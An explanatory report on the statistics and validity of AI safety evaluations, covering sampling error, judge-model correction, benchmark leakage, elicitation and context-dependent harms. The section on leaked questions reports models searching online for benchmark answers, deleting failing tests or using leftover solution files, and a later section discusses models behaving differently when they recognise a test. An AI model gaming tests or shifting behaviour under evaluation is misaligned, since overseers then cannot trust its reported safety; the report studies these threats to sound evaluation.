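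Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible, accurate within the test setting (internal validity), and able to predict behaviour outside it (external validity). Sampling and grading errors mainly threaten internal validity, but external validity is harder to show.

### Sampling error

Suppose a test sends 1,000 independent requests and the model never fails. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The usual way to put this is that 0.3 percent is the upper 95 percent bound. In a million uses of the same kind, a model at that bound would fail 3,000 times. A good approximation for any clean run is 3 divided by the number of trials:

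| Independent trials, all without failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A few failures raise the bound quickly. Three in 1,000 trials put it at about 0.8 percent.

Running 300,000 short trials is not very expensive, but writing 300,000 genuinely different requests is much harder. A judge model that wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000 would also produce 300 false alarms that somebody has to check.

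The arithmetic also depends on the trials being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 50 requests sent 20 times each, and the model's response depends almost entirely on the request. The test then provides about 50 independent observations, and the upper bound is nearly 6 percent. Paraphrased requests cause the same problem to a lesser degree. An evaluation report should therefore give the number of distinct requests as well as the number of trials.

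Sampling error also affects whether a model reaches a pass mark. The Chinese standard sets a pass mark of 90 percent on 1,000 questions. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89 percent will average 890, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it will reach 900 about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91 percent will fail about one time in eight. If a company tested the weaker model on three fresh samples and filed only the best result, its chance of passing would be about 42 percent, so it matters whether a regulator sees every attempt.

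A regulator could guard against lucky passes by requiring about 916 acceptable answers, which a model at exactly 90 percent would reach one time in twenty. But the model at 91 percent would then fail nearly three times out of four. A bigger sample works better, because with 10,000 questions and the original mark, the model at 89 percent would pass less than one time in a thousand. Very small samples prove almost nothing. The score of 0.50 that puzzled the reviewer at BNP Paribas came from ten responses, so it is consistent with any true rate between about 19 and 81 percent.

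### The benchmark and the questions it stands for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes two things a single accuracy figure can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been included.

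Suppose the model solves 18 of the provider's 40 hacking exercises on every attempt and never solves the other 22. Its benchmark accuracy is 45 percent, with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. But the exercises are only a sample of the hacking problems that someone could have written. If they are a random sample, the model's accuracy on the wider set could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent.

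For n questions with k runs each, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is roughly

B/n + W/(n × k)

where B is the variation between questions and W is the variation between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. A provider that runs its 40 exercises a thousand times each will learn a great deal about those 40 exercises and hardly anything more about hacking in general.

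This matters for the Code's "similarly safe or safer" exception, under which the provider can skip external evaluation of a smaller model that solves 15 exercises because the current one solves 18. The smaller model is weaker on these 40 exercises, but that is little evidence that it is weaker on the wider set. Even if the two models differ on only three exercises, and the current model wins all three, a fair coin would produce that result one time in eight. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

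Keller and colleagues estimate both quantities for 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). Their preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of parts, chiefly the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution. Because this method uses every AI model's answers to estimate how hard each question is, it can often give narrower intervals than a simple average, with similar point estimates.

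The method also shows where the variation comes from. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task, but some of its questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question. A provider can find and fix trouble with particular questions more easily than errors that appear only on some attempts.

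However, the method needs more assumptions than a simple average, although evaluators can check some of them against the data. It also helps less with rare violations, because three failures in 1,000 trials provide very little information about which requests are risky. Generalized accuracy extends only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. If all 40 exercises involve websites, no statistical method will show how the model performs against industrial control systems.

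Compliance decisions nearly always need generalized accuracy, because any harm comes from a model's answers outside the test. An evaluation that reports only how precisely it measured accuracy on the benchmark will look more certain than it should.

### One correct answer and sixteen

An average also doesn't show whether a model is reliable. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure reliability on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then estimated the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that all 16 answers are right when the model answers each of a family's four questions four times.

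The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 right for only 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families, averaging 85.8 percent. Small differences in single-answer accuracy, the usual measure, became large differences in consistency. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first and 29.4 points behind on the second.

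Part of this is arithmetic, because any error among the 16 answers fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent would give it a perfect family about 70 percent of the time. The actual rate was 92.4 percent, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

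These figures overstate how often models fail simple tasks in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. Individual human testers were right 90.8 percent of the time on the final set of original questions, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured how consistent people would be across 16 answers. The study did not measure safety directly, but it shows how inconsistent a model with a good average score can be, even in late 2026.

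The right measure depends on who suffers from a failure. If a model wrongly denies being an AI in 2 percent of conversations, roughly 2 percent of users get a false answer, and the average describes the problem well. But an attacker can try again. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will more likely than not comply with the request at least once in 14 attempts. If its failures depend on the wording instead, repeating the request won't help the attacker, but rephrasing it might. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that tests with one standard wording per request miss much of this effect. For refusals, a provider should therefore report both the average and how often the model refuses every version of a request on every try.

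Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make this kind of reliability a standard part of AI 800-2. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task, and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. More recent models have done better, at least on elementary questions. GPT-6 Astra got 83.4 percent of the families in *Humanity's First Exam* entirely right, and its successor got 92.4 percent. Even so, as the researchers advised, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone.

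### When the judge model is wrong

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every answer gets the right grade. Judge models make two kinds of mistakes. They miss some violations and they flag some clean outputs. A judge's sensitivity is the share of violations that it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The share of outputs it flags combines the two:

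flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

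Suppose a judge model flags 3 percent of outputs, catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean outputs. The true violation rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1 percent. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 300, of which about 102 are violations and 198 are false alarms. It also misses about 11 violations. A provider that reported the raw 3 percent would overstate its model's violation rate by a factor of about 2.6.

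Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates a rate when the true rate is low and understates it when the true rate is high. Raw scores therefore tend to show too many violations for a well-behaved model and too few for a very unsafe one.

People have to label outputs to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, and when violations are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the judge in the example wrongly flagged 3 percent of clean outputs instead of 2, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it wrongly flagged 1 percent, the rate would be 2.2 percent. If people had labelled 200 clean outputs and 100 violations to measure the judge's errors, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from 0 to roughly 3 percent, even with 10,000 outputs in the test. With 3,000 labelled clean outputs, it would narrow to about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Labelling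 those 3,000 outputs at two minutes each would take 100 hours, so judge models reduce the need for human graders much less than one would expect from their low price.

Lee and colleagues describe a way to use fewer labels. The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, with perhaps ten violating and ten clean outputs, and uses it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. When violations are rare, most of the labels should go to clean outputs.

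#### How well judge models agree with people

Published checks vary widely, and the way researchers report them can hide important errors. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade responses to harmful requests and compared its grades with a human annotator's on 185 of them. On whether a response gave useful harmful content, the two graders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A detector that searched for set phrases did far worse, labelling less than 1 percent of responses unsafe and missing most of the cases that Claude caught.

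The same study shows why raw agreement can mislead. Two judge models gave the same verdict on 95.2 percent of responses, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. When unsafe responses are rare, two judges will agree on most responses just by calling nearly everything safe. If each flagged 8 percent of responses at random, they would still agree about 85 percent of the time.

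*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge model with safety experts on 270 responses. They agreed on 86.7 percent. The judge missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 clean responses. The study reports these as a false negative rate of 9.6 percent and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, but those are shares of all 270 responses. The study's other figures imply about 195 violations and 75 clean responses, so the judge missed around 13 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged around 13 percent of the clean responses. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in eight answers from a model that never broke a rule. This was tolerable in the study because most of the responses were violations, but the error would be too large for a provider measuring a rare failure.

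The human labels also have errors. The two experts in that study agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This is a problem for compliance testing, much of which concerns regulated advice. An overall agreement figure can hide the weakness if most of the labelled sample is about violence.

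In the audit for *Humanity's First Exam*, a second model reviewed answers that the benchmark's judge had marked wrong and questioned about 3 percent of those verdicts. This suggests that the judge rarely rejected correct answers. But the audit didn't cover answers that the judge had accepted, so it doesn't show how often wrong answers passed. In a safety test, checking only the outputs that the judge flagged would likewise leave every missed violation undiscovered.

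#### Reusing a judge on another model

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test outputs as on the labelled ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with human labels and found that these rates often differ. Attacks can produce garbled outputs unlike those used to validate the judge. Judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's, and some kinds of harm are harder to grade than others.

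Reusing a judge's measured error rates avoids the expense of labelling more data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a small set of pairs labelled by people to correct for the judge's errors across 65,704 pairs of review comments on scientific papers. The judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With only three errors in 94, its true specificity could be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. The paper also states that it assumes the error rates apply to comparisons between two human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no such pairs.

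Comparisons between two models are especially unreliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When it is 0.3, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected rate. Fiedler had judge models grade exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one judge's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

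Lee and colleagues seem more optimistic, since they show that the correction remains valid when the test outputs differ from the labelled ones. The two papers are compatible because the correction allows for a change in how common violations are, as long as the judge's error rates on violations and on clean outputs stay the same. It doesn't allow for a judge that is less accurate on one model's outputs than on another's. A provider that wants to show its new model is no more dangerous than its old one should therefore have people label outputs from both, and report the judge's error rates for each. This removes much of the saving from reuse, but a wrong answer could excuse a more dangerous model from outside evaluation.

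### Test questions in the training data

Even a perfectly graded test can mislead if some of its questions were in the model's training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions were, and the model answers all 300 acceptably but only 86 percent of the other 700. It will score 90.2 percent and pass a 90 percent mark. A confidence interval around that score won't reveal the problem, because it covers only sampling error, and a larger sample of the same questions would contain the same share of leaked ones.

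The standard remedy for leakage is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions to show what the test is like and kept the rest secret. The public questions rank models almost exactly as the full set does. If a model later did much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, that would be a sign of leakage.

NIST is trying the same approach on a larger scale. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will grade models on data made exclusively for it (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text.

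Keeping test questions secret only partly protects a result. Training on a benchmark's format can raise a score even if every question is new. Secret questions also lose some protection each time an evaluator sends them to a company's servers, unless the company agrees not to store them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good, which makes a result harder to challenge. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI safety institute has proposed a compromise in which an evaluation's purpose and methods are published in full, but details that would help attackers or contaminate later tests are withheld.

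Some models find the answers during the test. The network lists cases in which models searched for benchmark answers online, removed tests that their code was failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access and have people or software search the logs for cheating. However, cutting off internet access makes the test less like real use, so it may reduce external validity while improving internal validity.

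Fresh secret questions expose a model that has memorised answers, but they are less likely to expose one whose developer has trained it to handle exactly the kinds of request in the test. A NIST draft on AI evaluation discusses the risk of training for the test as Goodhart's law, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights.

### Weak elicitation

Leaked questions usually make a model look more capable than it is, while weak elicitation usually makes it look less capable. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example by improving the instructions, giving it tools or allowing it more time to reason. A provider that benefits from a low score, as under the Code's exception for similar models, has little reason to do this well.

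*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much reasoning effort can affect a model's score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 35.3 percent of the question families entirely right at low effort and 67.6 percent at maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 8.0 percent with almost no reasoning to 44.7 percent at high effort. But Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at both levels, and extra reasoning helped much more with mathematics than with pictures. An auditor therefore can't correct a low-effort score by adding a standard allowance, and somebody has to rerun the test with the better settings.

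Safeguards can also lower a capability score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 percent of attempts at these harmless questions, and its consistency score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4 percent if refusals counted as correct. Refusals are likely to be far more common in a hacking test. The score would then reflect both the model's ability and its refusals, which an attacker may be able to get round. The network advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

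Its main remedy is to search carefully for good settings, using different questions from those that produce the final score. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune the instructions and settings on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. Otherwise they may choose settings that happen to suit the test questions, and overestimate the model.

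Reserving only part of a small benchmark for the final score makes that score imprecise. If the provider reserves a quarter of its 40 hacking exercises, a model that solves none of those ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more, but for specialised risks there may be few good questions to divide.

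Elicitation can't prove the upper limit of a model's abilities. It shows what one team achieved with its own skills, time and computing budget, and an attacker with a better method may get more out of the same model. A provider can make its claim that a model lacks an ability more credible by recording which settings it tried, how much effort it put in and whether the score was still rising when it stopped. If the score was still rising, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do and shouldn't count as evidence of inability.

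### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being evaluated. Its score then describes its behaviour under test, which could be better or worse than its behaviour with users. Running more trials doesn't help, because each one has the same flaw. There is also no correction formula like the one for judge models, because nobody knows how large the shift is.

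The best available remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use in content, format and length. The network also advises evaluators to read transcripts, report any in which the model mentions being tested, and discuss how that might affect the result. A provider could compare results for transcripts with and without such remarks, and a large difference would be a serious warning.

A small difference would prove much less. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network calls measuring this unspoken awareness an open line of research. Realistic tests are also slow to build, and fully realistic tests of the most dangerous capabilities would be unsafe and illegal. Records of real use can eventually show whether a model behaves as it did in testing, but they don't exist when the provider has to decide whether to release the model.

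## Harms that depend on the user, the place and the use

Even a well-run test measures outputs, and the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. "Try going a day without food" is ordinary diet advice for a healthy adult, but someone who takes insulin could end up in hospital by following it. A harm is context-dependent if nobody can identify it from the output alone, because it depends on who receives the output, where, in what sequence and for what use. The invented cases below show five sources of this dependence.

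| What the harm depends on | Output | Harmless when | Harmful when | What a single-prompt test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's condition | "Try going a day without food" | The user is a healthy adult | The user takes insulin | Ordinary diet advice |
| The course of the conversation | "It may just be indigestion, so rest and see how you feel" | The user mentioned heartburn after a big meal | The user reported crushing chest pain, heard "call an ambulance", and then played it down | Only the first reply, which was correct |
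| The system and tools around the model | A command that deletes a folder | A programmer reads it in a chat window | An agent runs it on a company's server | The same text in both cases |
| Language and local law | "Yes, you can record the call without telling the other person" | The user is in New York | The user is in Germany, where this is generally a crime | A correct answer, if the grader has New York in mind |
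| Accumulation over many users | "You might like Northside" | One home buyer gets this suggestion | Most Black buyers get it and most white buyers don't | A reasonable suggestion |

### The user's condition

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how the safety of an AI model's answers depends on the user's circumstances. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro six questions on each of eight health and finance themes, such as managing debt. The questions did not reveal who was asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. A judge model rated each answer twice on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular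 profile.

The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The judge without a user profile was therefore too lenient for highly vulnerable users and, if anything, slightly too strict for those with low vulnerability, and an average over all users would hide both errors.

Real users often mention something about themselves, which might help a model give safer advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They used either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those that regular users of AI models thought they would mention. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score for a generic user. The method of choosing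 facts made no significant difference, because users and professionals mostly picked the same ones.

No expert checked the judge's ratings. A judge that reads about illness and debt may lower its score because the profile sounds alarming, even if the advice is fine for that person. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects, but the same judge graded everything, so this doesn't rule out a bias in the judge. The study is good evidence that graders need to know who the user is, but weaker evidence for the size of the effect.

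### The course of a conversation

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6 percent. In longer conversations about these subjects, the figures were 56 and 86 percent. The single-message scores alone would not have revealed that Opus 4.1 failed about three times as often as Opus 4.5 in conversation. Part of the drop between the two tests may come from stricter grading, since the longer test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing.

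Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, isolated the effect of the user's behaviour. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots. When a chatbot offered outside help or set a limit, such as declining to diagnose the user, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or pushing back. The copies were identical up to that reply, so any later difference came from the reply or from chance.

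When the chatbots had no special instructions, user pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 points for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 points for advice on medication. Failure rates on these limits rose for more than 80 percent of the chatbots. A single-prompt test would have scored the chatbot as passing because it set the limit in its first reply.

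Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before they replied. Replies failed 66 percent of the time when the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 58 percent when it identified the risk but didn't include a plan for everything the situation required, and 14 percent when it identified the risk and included a plan for every required step. The cases in the last group may have been easier, but the figures suggest that testing whether a model can identify warning signs is a poor guide to whether it will act on them.

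The judge model used for grading matched the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of 612 decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about whether a reply was good enough, chance-corrected agreement was only moderate, at 0.66.

Medical chatbots can fail in a similar way. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three deployed chatbots that advise people how urgently they need care. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the simulated user to seek emergency care, then withdrew its advice when the user played the symptom down without giving any new medical information. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models become less committed to their initial answer when a user keeps raising other possible explanations, and that they also get worse at recognising the correct explanation when the user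 suggests it.

### The system and tools around the model

The *SAFE-Teen* experiment also tested the effect of a few instructions. The researchers ran every scenario without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and again with one that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and point to people who could help. With the prompt, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 percent, and every chatbot improved.

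However, the improvement was uneven. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. The instructions explicitly mentioned emotional dependence, but the chatbot has to detect indirect signs on its own. A provider that cites the lower overall rate should therefore also report the rate for each criterion.

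Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these overall rates are not the chance that a teenager gets a bad reply. In the comparison between teenagers who accepted help and those who declined it, failure rates without the instructions were much lower, at 19.9 and 23.7 percent. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a report should specify which one it uses.

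Developers' own results also show that a model's behavior depends on the system prompt. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects, and that changing the system prompt on its website largely dealt with the problem. It also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than without them.

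A company that pays to use a model in its own product doesn't automatically get the instructions that the provider gives the model on its website. Testing only the website can therefore understate the risk of a careless customer's app, and testing only the model without those instructions can overstate the risk of the website. A provider should report both results.

### Language and local law

There is less evidence about how language affects safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese conversations. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third, and models specialised for medicine dropped below 4.0. Safety can therefore decline during a conversation in Japanese too, but these results don't show whether the same models are safer in English. To find out, researchers would need to send equivalent requests in both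 languages and have fluent speakers grade the answers on the same scale.

Some correct answers depend on the country, so translating the test isn't enough. Anthropic's crisis banner directs users to the 988 Lifeline in the US and Canada, the Samaritans in the UK and Life Link in Japan. If a chatbot gave the number 988 to someone in London, it would pass a script that checked for any crisis number, but the number wouldn't connect that person with help. Both the chatbot and the script would need the user's location.

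Testing every language also takes a lot of human work. The EU has 24 official languages, and sending the same requests in all of them takes little effort. But people would have to check the judge model in each language, which would take 2,400 hours at the earlier estimate of 100 hours per check. A provider could start with the languages that most of its users speak and those in which its model is weakest, and state which languages it didn't test.

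### Accumulation over many users

Some harms appear only in a pattern of outputs. Suppose a chatbot suggests the Northside neighbourhood to 45 percent of white home buyers and 60 percent of Black home buyers with the same budget and needs. Each suggestion is reasonable on its own, but together they steer people to different neighbourhoods by race. A tester would need about 170 conversations per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual significance level. With 20 per group, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

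The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, studied this problem by asking several language models to recommend houses. NFHA and 17 other organisations drew on that experience in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which argues that evaluators make their most important decisions at the start, when they define what to measure. Without civil rights guidance at that stage, they can carry out every later step correctly and still miss discrimination.

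The letter's signatories ask NIST to recommend tests for both disparate treatment and disparate impact in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment here means a model gives different outputs for identical inputs because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group, even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. The signatories also want separate results for each protected group, benchmarks for particular fields, and monitoring after release.

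Much of the testing for housing discrimination can be automated. To test for disparate treatment, a script can send a model the same request thousands of times, changing only the buyer's stated race. But buyers rarely state their race, and a model may respond instead to a name, a current address or a mention of housing vouchers. Disparate impact is harder to test because it depends on who uses the product, what they ask and whether they follow its suggestions.

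NFHA also found that automated scoring missed some failures in its housing study. People who checked the raw data found invented information and faults in the templates that generated the requests. A faulty template can corrupt thousands of results, so checking even a small sample by hand is worth the time.

Accumulation also matters for harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks under the EU's Code of Practice. A slight slant that hardly matters in one answer about a tax proposal could affect a referendum if it appeared in ten million answers, although a grader might reasonably call any one of them fair.

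### When tests overstate harm

Outputs can also look more dangerous than they prove to be. In biology, an answer that would impress an examiner may be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the others had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

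The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant.

Benchmark results from the same period were much more worrying. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40 percent on troubleshooting virology experiments. The best was o3, one of the models that Hong and colleagues' participants could use. But all the models did worse than the median expert at fixing errors in laboratory protocols.

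In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with models of the same generation and some with only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the models often did better still on their own. Novices therefore lost some of the models' ability even on computer-based tasks, and the laboratory trial found that models gave no clear benefit in completing the whole sequence.

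Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. Benchmark questions come from experts who use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Forty percent of the people who had access to models never uploaded a picture of their work.

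The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

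The models are also old now, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, so a regulator shouldn't cite it to clear a model released in late 2026. The result still shows that a high benchmark score can't be converted directly into a probability that a novice will succeed. Getting better evidence is slow, though. The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and its results came out six months after it ended.

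Safety tests for mental health chatbots can also overstate harm. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared the results of one such chatbot, Ash, on four published safety tests with 20,000 of its real conversations. Ash failed 0.4 to 11.27 percent of the time on test questions about suicide and self-harm. In the real conversations, a judge model flagged suicide or self-harm content, and clinicians reviewed cases that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three conversations in which someone at risk of self-harm received no crisis information, or 0.38 percent of those the judge had flagged. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

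Part of this difference comes from how the tests work. The 30 questions about suicide, of which Ash directly answered 11.27 percent, included some that clinicians had rated as very low risk. GPT-5 answered all of the very low-risk questions and none of the very high-risk ones, which seems sensible, but its average of 54.4 percent looks very poor if every direct answer counts as a failure. The tests also used Ash's model without the classifier and crisis banner that protect real users.

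The audit probably missed some failures as well. Clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged, and for the second 10,000 the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three of four runs. Three known failures in 20,000 conversations would scale to about 150 in a million. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be from about 30 to 440, not counting any the judge missed.

### Automating the context

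Many of these experiments were largely automated, which suggests that evaluators can address the problem by adding context to automated tests. They can give a judge model a user profile, have another model play the user, and use software to check real conversations after release. These methods recover much of what a single-prompt test misses, but each relies on assumptions about people that somebody has to check.

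#### User profiles

Giving the judge a profile of the user lets it take the user's condition into account with almost no extra work. This assumes that the profiles cover the people who will be harmed and that the judge can identify what is dangerous for them. Kempermann and colleagues used three profiles per vulnerability level for each theme, and they don't present these as a representative sample. A provider could add profiles based on census data or complaints, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions, five age groups and 24 languages make 1,200 combinations.

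#### Simulated users

Tests in which a model plays the user can reproduce how a conversation develops, including pushback and gradual disclosure. They depend on the model behaving enough like the person it is playing. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested this assumption with 17 models and eight questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

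On a questionnaire with nine items scored from 0 to 3, for example, a real person might score 12 with four severe symptoms and no others, while a simulated patient would be more likely to spread the points over all nine items. Testing a chatbot only on simulated patients might therefore never include someone who sleeps and eats well but has severe suicidal thoughts. Larger models, different prompts and more reasoning didn't solve the problem.

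Simulated patients may also be too cooperative. In *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental health support, human patients accounted for most of the moments when a patient didn't immediately agree or engage. *SAFE-Teen* avoids this problem by scripting its simulated teenager's resistance. Clinicians judged the simulated teenager fairly realistic, although no teenagers checked the replies.

Tests that use scripted resistance don't show how often real users resist. Suppose a chatbot fails 10 percent of the time when a user accepts a limit and 22 percent of the time when the user pushes back. The overall failure rate is 11.2 percent if one user in ten pushes back, and 16 percent if half of them do. The tests can measure the failure rate in each case, but the share of users who push back has to come from real conversations.

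#### Scenario tests on the complete product

A scenario test examines the finished product in a planned situation, so the results reflect the effects of system prompts, tools and safeguards. *SIM-UT*, for instance, sent its simulated patients to the chatbots' WhatsApp number, which meant the test included the software around the model. An agent might be tested on a copy of a company's server with a few traps in it. Relying on the results means assuming that the planned situations include the dangerous ones and that the product won't change much after the test.

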